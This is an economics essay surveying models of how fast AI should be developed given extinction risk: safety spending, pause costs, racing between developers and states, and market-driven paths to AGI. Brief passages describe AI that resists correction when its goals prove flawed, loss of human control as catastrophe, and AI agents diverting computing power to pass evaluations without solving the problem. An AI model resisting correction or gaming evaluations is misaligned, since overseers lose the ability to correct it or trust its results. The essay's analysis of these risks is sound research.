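
Someone else can run a bankrupt developer's chips, but nobody could try again if AI killed everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of this risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The value of a year, *V*, does not include this risk. We can include it by assuming that a single decision-maker without rivals controls the arrival date and that more time to prepare makes arrival safer.

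### When the value of an earlier year turns negative

Let *q* be the chance that arrival causes extinction, and let Δ be the amount by which one more year of preparation lowers that chance. Arrival one year earlier is then worth:

*V*ᵣ = (1 − *q*)*V* − *qU* − Δ*L*

Here *U* is the value of a year of ordinary life just before arrival, and *L* is the value of the whole future after a successful arrival, which extinction would destroy. Both are measured in years of present consumption and valued as of today. The formula extends the one for *V*, and neither comes from a published paper.

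If arrival goes well, people gain *V*, as before. If it kills everyone, it does so a year sooner, and they lose a year of ordinary life. The last term is the cost of skipping a year of preparation, which raises the chance of losing the whole future by Δ. People should pay for later arrival instead of earlier arrival when:

Δ*L* > (1 − *q*)*V* − *qU*

Putting numbers into this requires a price for life itself. The US health department's lowest figure for a year of life, $282,000, is about five times what an average American consumes in a year. With that price, *θ* = 2, impatience of 2% and growth of 30% after arrival in ten years, *U* is 4.2 years of consumption and *L* is about 243. *L* includes the lives of later generations, discounted only for impatience. If the risk at arrival is 5%, the results are:

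| Yearly fall in risk (percentage points) | Value of arrival one year earlier (years of consumption) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.87 |
| 1 | −2.1 |

Without any risk, the value would be 0.59. A constant 5% risk reduces it to 0.35, and the value falls to zero if each year of preparation lowers the risk by 0.14 percentage points. Under the rule *P* = *V*/*κ*, with *κ* at 1, optimal world spending on earlier arrival is $59 trillion without risk and about $10 trillion if the 5% risk falls by 0.1 points a year. If the risk falls by more than 0.14 points a year, optimal spending is zero.

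With logarithmic utility (*θ* = 1), the value doesn't reach zero until the yearly fall is 1.3 points. The rich future is worth more in this case, so extinction would destroy more, but the gain from reaching that future sooner rises by a larger factor.

### How much risk faster growth can justify

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider a simpler choice, in which a social planner either builds transformative AI now or never builds it. Without AI, consumption grows at 1.75% a year forever. Building it would make growth much faster but might kill everyone. For 30% growth and impatience at 3%, one column of the table gives the largest chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept. The other column assumes that extinction is certain and gives the shortest wait before it that the planner would accept.

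| *θ* | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Shortest acceptable wait for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(The text of the paper gives 0.0028% for *θ* = 1.5, which is a slip. Its own table of results has 0.28%.)

Another case is AI that starts out with the right goals but resists correction when those goals turn out to be flawed. The planner with *θ* = 1.5 would accept about a 1.2% chance that this would kill everyone after 50 years. If the danger instead grew with consumption, the same planner would accept it only if the yearly risk levelled off at no more than about 0.009%.

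Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. The pattern in the table is convincing, but the tiny numbers at the bottom depend on a questionable choice of units. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With *θ* = 2, people are so close to the ceiling of utility that they would value one year of life at about 47,000 years of consumption. American agencies value it at about five years. Repeating the calculation with five raises the acceptable risk from 0.001% to about 9% at *θ* = 2, and from 0.28% to about 18% at *θ* = 1.5. A planner with a high *θ* is still cautious but would not reject every gamble.

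In all these cases, AI only makes people richer. Jones had earlier studied an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He was surprised to find that fairly large risks can be worth taking if the AI also reduces ordinary mortality. People who are already comfortable gain much more from living longer than from consuming more.

### Counting only people who are alive today

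Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this idea furthest. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He thinks AI development is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison its critics often make.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, they would have about 1,400 years left. A launch therefore raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how many years of life a successful launch adds. If it added only 20, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

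The more useful model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting has a cost, because each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. The best moment to launch comes when:

yearly fall in risk = 2.5% × (1 − *q*) − 0.07%

The right-hand side is the chance of dying during the wait and missing a launch that would have worked, minus a small correction for mortality after a launch. The condition is similar to the one for *V*ᵣ, with deaths in place of lost consumption. If *q* is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points.

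Solving for the date gives these waits:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves very slowly, people gain too little from waiting to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. When it improves very fast, they don't need to wait long. The longest waits occur only when safety improves at a moderate rate and the initial risk is high.

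Other assumptions can move the best launch date earlier or later. If the initial risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years, because the centuries that a successful launch would add count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best. But at these rates of discounting and safety progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately if the initial risk is above 34%, because waiting improves people's chance of getting that future.

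### Fast development and a late pause

Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Before that, they can only study weaker systems. He assumes very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and much slower progress after that. In most of his scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of months or a few years between building AGI and deploying it widely.

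If the decision-maker can also change how long it takes to build AGI, it is often best to build it sooner than planned and then pause before deploying it. Someone could therefore rationally pay both to build AGI sooner and to delay its deployment. For example, building it two years sooner and then testing it for a year would bring the arrival date *T* forward by only one year, but the deployed system would be much safer.

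Safety tests improve the plan further, because the decision-maker can launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In the model, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. A single pass is weak evidence of safety, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

Medical progress without AGI would strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom calculates that if people expected ordinary research to slow ageing by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for AGI with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years.

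He doesn't treat these results as policy advice. A real pause might come too early, move development to secret or military programmes, or never end. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it could also cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability.

### Objections to counting only the living

The most important objection is that extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Bostrom leaves this out on purpose. He notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

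Even limited concern for future people makes waiting easier to justify. Suppose each person cares about them as much as about ten more lives like their own after a successful launch. A 20% risk then has to fall by only about 0.2 percentage points a year to justify waiting, instead of 1.9.

Critics also object that living people want more than years of healthy life. Many want their children to grow up, or want humanity to continue after they die, and some would dislike a world transformed by superintelligence even if it made them immortal. One critic complained that the choice of moral view determines the answer before the modelling starts.

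He replied that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. On the larger question, he said he doesn't endorse this moral view as the whole truth, but that its implications are worth knowing because it may be part of a better view. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

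The last point is true but doesn't show that voters are indifferent to extinction. The reply about families is also incomplete. Parents and children would both die in a catastrophe, and the wish for humanity to survive is a reason for caution that has no equivalent in favour of speed. The model is most useful for showing that people would die because of delay.

Another objection is that failure could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to dominate everyone else permanently. In the formula for *V*ᵣ, this would make *L* larger and strengthen the case for preparation.

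### Why faster growth might reduce total risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth can make humanity safer, which can justify speed even if future generations count. Humanity may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. As people get richer, they care less about further consumption and more about staying alive, so they spend a larger share of income on safety.

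In their model, as Growiec and Prettner present it, the yearly risk of extinction is:

constant × *C*^*ε* × *x*^*β*

Here *C* is consumption, *x* is the share of output that people don't set aside for safety, and the exponents *ε* and *β* measure how strongly *C* and *x* affect the risk. If *ε* is 1 and *β* is 2, a tenfold rise in *C* multiplies the risk by ten, unless people offset it by cutting *x* from 100% to about 32%. Humanity survives in the long run only if *x* falls towards zero fast enough.

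Faster growth can reduce the total risk of extinction by shortening the dangerous period. Suppose the world faces a 0.5% risk of extinction each year until it can afford good protection, which will take 100 years. The chance of extinction in that time is 39%. If growth doubles and the period shrinks to 50 years, the chance falls to 22%. In this example, faster growth lowers the total risk as long as it less than doubles the yearly risk.

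The argument works best for dangers that persist while technology stays at a certain level, such as the risk of nuclear war. Gan calls this state hazard, as opposed to step hazard, the danger of creating a more powerful system whose properties nobody knows. Going faster shortens the exposure to state hazard but leaves the same number of dangerous steps, with less time to prepare for each. If most of the danger from AI comes from those steps, the argument gives little support for reaching transformative AI sooner. It also assumes that richer societies spend more on safety, but they might fail to coordinate that spending.

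### Paying for safety instead of time

A decision-maker can also keep the arrival date and spend money to make arrival safer. Jones calculates how much would be worth spending. In his model, there is a single risk of extinction at the end of a decade, and people choose what share of income to spend on reducing it until then. The best share, *s*, satisfies:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = (effect of spending) × (remaining risk) × (value of life)

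The effect of spending is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of output when they faced a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

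His main case assumes a 1% risk. No amount of money can remove half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the benefit to people alive today. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the share to 29.5%.

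Nobody knows how well spending would reduce the risk, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mainly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

Delay might be a cheaper way to buy the same safety. In the main case, spending totals about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. With *θ* = 2, which he also assumes, arrival a year later costs 0.59 years of consumption, even if growth afterwards is explosive. If an extra year of preparation reduced the risk by as much, waiting would cost less than half as much as the spending. Spending and delay also work together, since researchers need both money and time.

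### What a pause would cost

Gan estimates what customers would lose if a developer slowed down for safety. In his scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Under one policy, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original path up to a year late and uses any spare chips for more safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, but they get no services for the first two years, and a company would find it very hard to survive that gap.

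The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. The fall to 8% therefore shows how the model behaves, and real safety research might achieve much less.

Investors would lose money more quickly than customers would. One investor, worried about his own shares, modelled an international two-year pause that starts in 2028 and slows AI progress to a fifth of its normal speed. He estimates that the S&P 500 index of large American companies would immediately fall 28%, or about $20 trillion, and would still be 18% lower a year later. AI developers, by his estimate, would lose 69% of their value.

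These numbers depend on his guess that investors in 2028 will expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040. The length of the pause makes little difference in his model. Share prices fall by 27.5% with a one-year pause and 29.6% with a four-year pause, partly because he expects regulation to keep progress at half its normal speed after the pause ends. His estimate for a two-year pause therefore includes the effect of this slower progress as well as the delay itself. A fall in share prices also measures the loss to shareholders, which can be very different from the loss to society.

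### The speed of safety progress

Whether people should pay for earlier or later arrival depends most on how much safer another year of preparation would make it. With a 5% risk at arrival, a planner with *θ* = 2 who counts future generations should wait if a year lowers the risk by more than 0.14 percentage points. In Bostrom's basic model, which counts only people alive now but includes the medicine they would gain, a year has to lower the risk by more than 2.3 points to justify waiting, so safety research would have to remove more than a third of the risk in that year. If the reduction is between these two thresholds, people who agree about the technology can disagree about whether to wait because some count future generations and others don't.

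Gan shows how much a regulator would have to know. Suppose it promises to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year. Without protection, the most capable system in his scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as that limit allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. He assumes each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the developer's computing power, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

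If safety research achieved nothing, a delay could make things worse, because a dangerous model already in use would have more months to cause a catastrophe. If the research achieved even a small part of what the scenario assumes, waiting would be clearly worthwhile. At a 75% risk, Bostrom's condition requires the risk to fall by only about half a percentage point a year, because there is little to gain from hurrying a launch that will probably fail.

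Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Amodei argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, a year of it is worth more now, and may be worth more still once researchers can study the system they plan to release.

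## How competition between developers changes spending

In addition to weighing the value of earlier transformative AI against its cost and danger, a developer with rivals wants to build it before they do, and may pay for that even if society gains very little.

Suppose two developers are certain to finish on the same day and split the profits. With *θ* = 2 and 30% growth, AI that arrives in ten years is worth about $1,500 trillion to the world, and getting it a month sooner is worth about $5 trillion. If developers capture 2.2% of the total, the profits are $33 trillion. A developer that finished a month earlier would take all the profits instead of half. It would gain $16.5 trillion, more than three times what society gained, while its rival would lose about $16.5 trillion.

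In practice, nobody knows the arrival dates, so a small lead matters less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lead improves a developer's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. In its main scenario, a month's head start over a single rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 52%. Here that would be worth about $0.6 trillion to the developer, far less than the $5 trillion value to society. Competition can therefore push spending above the social optimum or leave it well below.

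### How a patent race works

Economists first studied this problem for patents, where the first firm to finish gets everything. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the mathematical models to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). In these models, each firm chooses how much to spend on research, and spending more raises its chance of success in each period.

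In Lee and Wilde's version, firms pay for research every year until one of them succeeds. A firm should raise its yearly spending, *x*, until:

*h*′(*x*) × (prize − *J*) = 1

Here *h* is the firm's yearly rate of success, and *h*′(*x*) is how much one more dollar of yearly spending adds to it. *J* is the value to the firm of still being in the race. Success brings the prize but ends the race, so the firm gains only the prize minus *J*.

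A planner who ran both laboratories would subtract 2*J* instead of *J*, because success in one laboratory also makes the other's project worthless. The planner would therefore gain less from hurrying and spend less.

Suppose an invention is worth $1,200 billion to society and the first firm to succeed keeps all of that value. A firm that spends $20 billion a year has a success rate of 10% a year, and doubling that rate takes four times the money. The discount rate is 5%.

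| | Yearly spending per firm | Average wait | Value after research costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | $20 billion | 5.0 years | $800 billion |
| Two rivals | $91 billion | 2.3 years | $692 billion |

The race brings the invention forward by 2.7 years, but the extra research costs $108 billion more than that time is worth.

In Loury's model, firms instead pay for all their research at the start. Each firm then spends less when another rival enters, because its chance of winning falls, whereas in Lee and Wilde's version each firm spends more. AI developers' spending has features of both models, since they commit to data centres years ahead but can change their spending on staff and short-term computing more quickly. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that a protected monopolist does too little research, because customers get part of the benefit, while competition can lead to too much.

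### When imitation matters more than rivalry

The winner in the example keeps the whole benefit, which AI developers almost certainly won't. If it keeps less, the two rivals spend less:

| Share the winner keeps | Yearly spending per firm | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $91 billion | 2.3 years |
| 44% | $20 billion | 5 years |
| 10% | $1.3 billion | 19 years |
| 2.2% | $0.08 billion | 80 years |

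At 44%, the two errors cancel and the firms spend what the planner would. They spend too much above that point and too little below it. The balance point falls to 34% with three firms and about 18% with ten, because a smaller prize is enough to make firms overspend when they have more competitors.

If rivals copy AGI as quickly as they copy today's models, developers might keep only 2% to 5% of its value. Spending would then be far too low even with competition, ignoring the risk of catastrophe. Three developers that together kept 40% would be much closer to the point where spending is neither too low nor too high, at least if the first to build AGI took the whole 40%.

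The value of being first depends on how long a lead lasts. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies, one of which has better AI. Imitation narrows the gap between them, but the leader also learns from using its AI more widely and can spend the extra income on more hardware, which widens it. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the gap either closes or keeps growing until the leader dominates. The leader can dominate even without AI that rapidly improves itself.

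Sytsma assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human workers and that its owners can rely on it. These assumptions probably make lasting dominance more likely. But a developer that expects this outcome will compete for a prize many times larger than current profit margins suggest.

### Why rivals deploy when a planner would wait

Each firm bears only part of the harm it might cause, which gives it another reason to move too fast. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a firm that fully counts its own losses may deploy a system it expects to lose money on.

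Suppose deploying AGI costs $0.2 trillion and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, both rivals lose $5 trillion, whichever of them deployed it. If it is safe, the one that deployed first gets its whole value. Tan's formulas give the lowest value at which each decision-maker would deploy, in trillions of dollars:

| Reason to deploy | Catastrophe costs each rival $5 trillion | $10 trillion |
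|---|---|---|
| To avoid coming second | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| To make an expected profit | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| To benefit both rivals together | 2.75 | 5.25 |

If AGI is worth $1 trillion, a firm expects to lose $0.4 trillion if it deploys AGI and $1 trillion if its rival does, so it prefers to go first. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever firm deploys, so doubling it leaves the first row unchanged. Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region", and a worse catastrophe widens it.

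The effect is stronger if each firm thinks its own system is safer. If a firm thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, it would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, because it expects to lose $1.2 trillion by deploying and $1.5 trillion by letting its rival deploy.

This argument depends on the rival deploying if the firm doesn't. If both waited, neither would lose anything, which is better than an expected loss of $0.4 trillion. A firm that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too. Tan describes a race already under way, in which each firm expects the other to press ahead.

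Tan's remedies change the firms' payoffs. A firm could post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification, but to match the planner's choice, the collateral would have to be twice what each rival would lose in the catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, though he thinks smaller sums would help. Alternatively, the winner could promise the loser a share of the proceeds. In the first column of the example, a 45% share would remove the incentive to deploy too early.

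### Speed, safety and the number of firms

Competition can also change how developers divide the same budget. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend less on safety and more on speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it, but the firms still race. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

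Giving every firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms spend part of the extra money on safety and AGI becomes less dangerous, while above it AGI becomes more dangerous. Chip restrictions could therefore increase the danger in an industry with two or three developers but reduce it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a cautious public project is also better in some cases, partly because it could encourage private firms to slow down.

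Whether having fewer competitors is safer depends on the model. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the equilibrium less reckless. Advice to merge AI companies should therefore rest on evidence about how those companies compete, which none of these models provides.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan tries to separate the contest for the prize from the other reasons to hurry. He asks how much safer another month would have to make AI before a developer accepted the delay. With *N* competing developers, the required monthly fall in total hazard is:

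*Nr* + *c*(*N* − 1)*π*

The monthly discount rate, *r*, is 0.25%. It is multiplied by *N* because each developer bears the full loss from its own delay but only one *N*th of the harm from its speed. The strength of the contest, *c*, is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. (Gan writes *κ* for this, but here *κ* already stands for input growth.) The prize's share of what all developers stand to gain, *π*, is one half.

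With three developers, the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all of them, nobody could gain a lead, and a fall of 0.25% would be enough.

| | Required fall in hazard per month | Computing power used for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize awarded by lottery | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
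| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is mostly an input, because Gan reused the full-speed scenario from his work on pauses and chose the strength of the contest that would produce it. More usefully, he finds that impatience and shared risk alone can't explain such a fast race. How much the contest contributes is less clear. It accounts for 91% of the extra risk if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if he first makes each developer count all the harm from its own research.

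The common rule also maximises the developers' combined payoff, which excludes the loss to customers who would wait years for better AI. A social planner might therefore choose a time shorter than 69 months.

If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In an ordinary patent race, such spillovers leave a harmless invention underfunded, but here they would slow the development of a dangerous one. Actual open releases would slow developers less, because developers publish late and keep some of their research private.

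### Overspending without a race

Firms can build too much AI even without a prize for being first. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies many small firms whose AI agents divert some computing power from useful work, for example to pass an evaluation without solving the problem. More diversion across the economy raises the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Each owner knows about this risk but treats it as fixed, because one firm's purchases barely affect it.

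Suppose 1,000 firms each consider building a data centre that would earn $1 billion more than it costs but add $5 billion to the economy's expected losses. If all the firms share those losses equally, each firm bears only $5 million of the losses from its own data centre, so it builds the centre.

Pinter finds three effects that owners ignore:

- More AI capacity directly raises the chance of the common loss.
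- A higher chance of loss makes useful work less rewarding for the agents, so they divert more.
- When every firm expands, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which also encourages diversion.

In his one-sector economy, a small coordinated cut in capacity can therefore make people better off. The result reverses in a two-sector example. Adding AI to the device sector makes software scarcer and raises its price, so software agents do more useful work and total diversion falls. In this case, private firms build too little AI capacity for devices.

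Pinter also used frontier AI models to estimate realistic numbers for the one-sector economy. Their central estimates imply little diversion and little extra harm from the shared risk. This evidence is weak because nobody has measured those numbers, but it doesn't support large cuts in investment on these grounds.

### Rival states

Governments can face a similar choice. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. Exactly one of them gets AGI first, and acceleration means putting less effort into reducing risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, both countries tend to accelerate, even when both would be better off if neither did. If the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to hold back becomes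 more stable.

The RAND model's result seems to contradict Tan's claim that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Tan replies that the RAND model describes countries before a race begins, when they can still choose to cooperate, while his own model starts once each side expects the other to accelerate.

### Developers' calls for a common slowdown

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be "very hard" to get. In September, Amodei called for slower development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

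These statements suggest that, as most of the models assume, developers would rather slow down together than race. They are also consistent with Tan's view that voluntary pauses will fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. A firm in such a race would set the same condition as Hassabis, that everyone else pause too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models when two firms that care only about their own profits would keep to a safe pace without a government. Suppose their profits grow by 4% a year if both race, but by only 2% if both slow to half speed to stay level with safety research. Both then earn more by slowing down than by racing if racing carries a constant disaster risk above 2% a year, but they may still race. In the model, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only the safe pace is stable when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm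 expects the other to do.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a developer with hidden capabilities can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Distrust also makes pacing harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms race until disaster if one of them thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can also lead each firm to keep going until it has seen the other stop.

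The models disagree about how rivals respond when one developer holds back. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what they would keep if they didn't win it. In his main scenario, they hardly react to a small act of restraint and only partly follow a large one.

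In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that includes safety controls and audits but no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race. In his model, raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because developers respond by racing faster.

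Firms in an expensive race would want to slow down even without the risk of a catastrophe, so developers' support for a slowdown doesn't prove that they fear one. In the patent example without danger, each rival's position is worth $346 billion if they race and $400 billion if they agree to cut spending to the planner's level. Society also gains from that agreement when the winner keeps the whole benefit.

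If the winner keeps only 40%, however, the rivals already spend slightly too little, and the invention takes 5.5 years on average. An agreement that maximised their joint profit would lengthen the wait to 8.9 years, although the best wait for society is five. Critics who warn that government intervention could protect incumbents' profits therefore have a point, unless the slowdown also makes AI safer. Developers' use of the computing power they saved would be better evidence of their motives than their statements are. Firms that only wanted to save money would sell it or buy less, while firms worried about catastrophe would put much of it into safety research.

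## What a market-driven path to AGI looks like

If nobody coordinates the pace of AI development, customers and investors set it. A developer sells access to a model and uses the revenue, and the capital it attracts, to build a larger model that can do more tasks, so customers spend more. This continues until a developer builds AGI, the money runs out or someone interrupts the process.

### How a developer divides its computing power

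In his interview with Patel, Amodei gave a simplified example of a developer that buys $100 billion of computing a year. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, so it makes a profit of $50 billion.

A developer couldn't last long by using all its computing for training, because it would have no revenue and would struggle to raise money for the next year's chips. Nor could it last by only serving customers, who would leave as soon as rivals released better models. Amodei claims only that the best share for training is far from both 0% and 100%, not that it is exactly half.

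The developer has to order its computing before it knows how much customers will want. If every dollar of computing used for customers brings in $3, as in his example, mistakes about demand have these effects, in billions of dollars:

| What customers want to buy | Computing for customers | Computing left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 80 | −40 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
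| 240 | 80 | 20 | 140 |

Stronger demand therefore brings profit but leaves less computing for research that year. Amodei concluded that a developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. Patel asked whether Anthropic, which had told investors to expect profits from 2028, was planning to buy too little computing. Amodei said the date was only a best guess and that Anthropic could make a profit in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit that spring, when it was short of chips.

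Anthropic's accounts fit the rest of the model less well. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion of computing in the first half of 2026 went to paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Under the model, excess demand should have reduced the computing used for research, but Anthropic left some demand unmet instead. It could afford to because each dollar of computing used for paying customers brought in nearly $7. A developer with such high margins can choose how much research to do, at least for a while.

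Anthropic may be unusual in this, since Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* estimates that similar amounts of computing go to training models and to serving customers.

### Running the loop until it meets a limit

Now let Amodei's developer stand for the whole industry, and let computing triple every year, which is his estimate of the current rate. The industry pays for computing a year before using it and reinvests all its revenue. In billions of dollars:

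| Year | Computing used | Revenue | Investors' money needed for next year | Computing if investors add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 450 | 450 | 150 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 225 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 4,050 | 4,050 | 338 |
| 5 | 8,100 | 12,150 | 12,150 | 506 |
| 6 | 24,300 | 36,450 | 36,450 | 759 |

The industry is profitable every year but still needs investors to pay for half of the next year's computing. Without them, computing would grow only 1.5-fold a year and take almost 11 years, instead of four, to reach the level of year 5.

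The tripling can't continue beyond about year 6. Computing in that year would take more than four fifths of the world's saving at today's level, and AI revenue would equal nearly three quarters of the world's wage bill, so AI would already have to be doing most human work. Computing in year 7 would take two thirds of world output. Faster economic growth would delay the limit by only about ten months. If output grew by 20% a year, the top of the range that Amodei thinks possible, it would be 2.5 times as large after five years, and spending that triples every year grows that much in ten months.

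After that, spending on computing can grow only as fast as the economy. Even if both grew 20% a year, spending would take almost four years to double, when it had previously doubled in less than eight months. If AGI needed 200 times the spending of year 1, the loop would pay for it within five years. If it needed 1,000 times as much, the last fourfold increase would take nearly eight more years. Better chips and algorithms would shorten both waits, but the slowdown would remain. On a market-driven path, AGI is therefore more likely to arrive while spending is growing rapidly than in the years just after.

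The loop can also stall much earlier. Suppose customers in year 2 want $300 billion of services instead of $450 billion. Research then gets $200 billion of computing instead of $150 billion, and the industry breaks even. If investors then supply no new money, total computing stays at $300 billion in year 3. If demand recovers to $450 billion that year, research gets $150 billion of computing instead of the planned $450 billion. Weak demand in year 2 therefore gives research an extra $50 billion of computing that year but leaves it $300 billion short in year 3.

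### Gradual and abrupt paths

People who expect explosive growth disagree about what the years before it will look like. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has long defended a gradual view, in which AI earns trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On this view, AI that can do half of a job arrives before AI that can do all of it, and customers pay for both.

On the abrupt view, capability jumps ahead of revenue. AI might become good enough at AI research to improve itself quickly while most companies are still learning to use older models, or a new kind of system might learn things that today's models can't.

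| | Gradual path | Abrupt path |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue before explosive growth | Trillions of dollars a year | Any amount, perhaps only hundreds of billions |
| Investment | Rises into the trillions along with revenue | Goes mostly into research and may look excessive compared with sales |
| Warning time | Years, with signs throughout the economy | Perhaps months, with signs mainly inside the developers |

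Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn about $120 billion a year. If that triples annually, it will take four years to reach $10 trillion, and if it doubles annually, more than six. On the gradual path, AI's growing share of the economy would therefore be visible to everyone, including governments, for several years. On the abrupt path, sales might fall just before the jump. If the developer in Amodei's example raised the research share of its computing from 50% to 90%, its revenue would drop from $150 billion to $30 billion, which outsiders could easily mistake for weak demand.

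AI revenue so far favours the gradual view, but how strongly depends on what the abrupt view predicts. Suppose supporters of the abrupt view had expected the jump to come when annual revenue was somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue has passed four of these six steps without a jump, so the odds of the abrupt view should fall to about a third of what they were.

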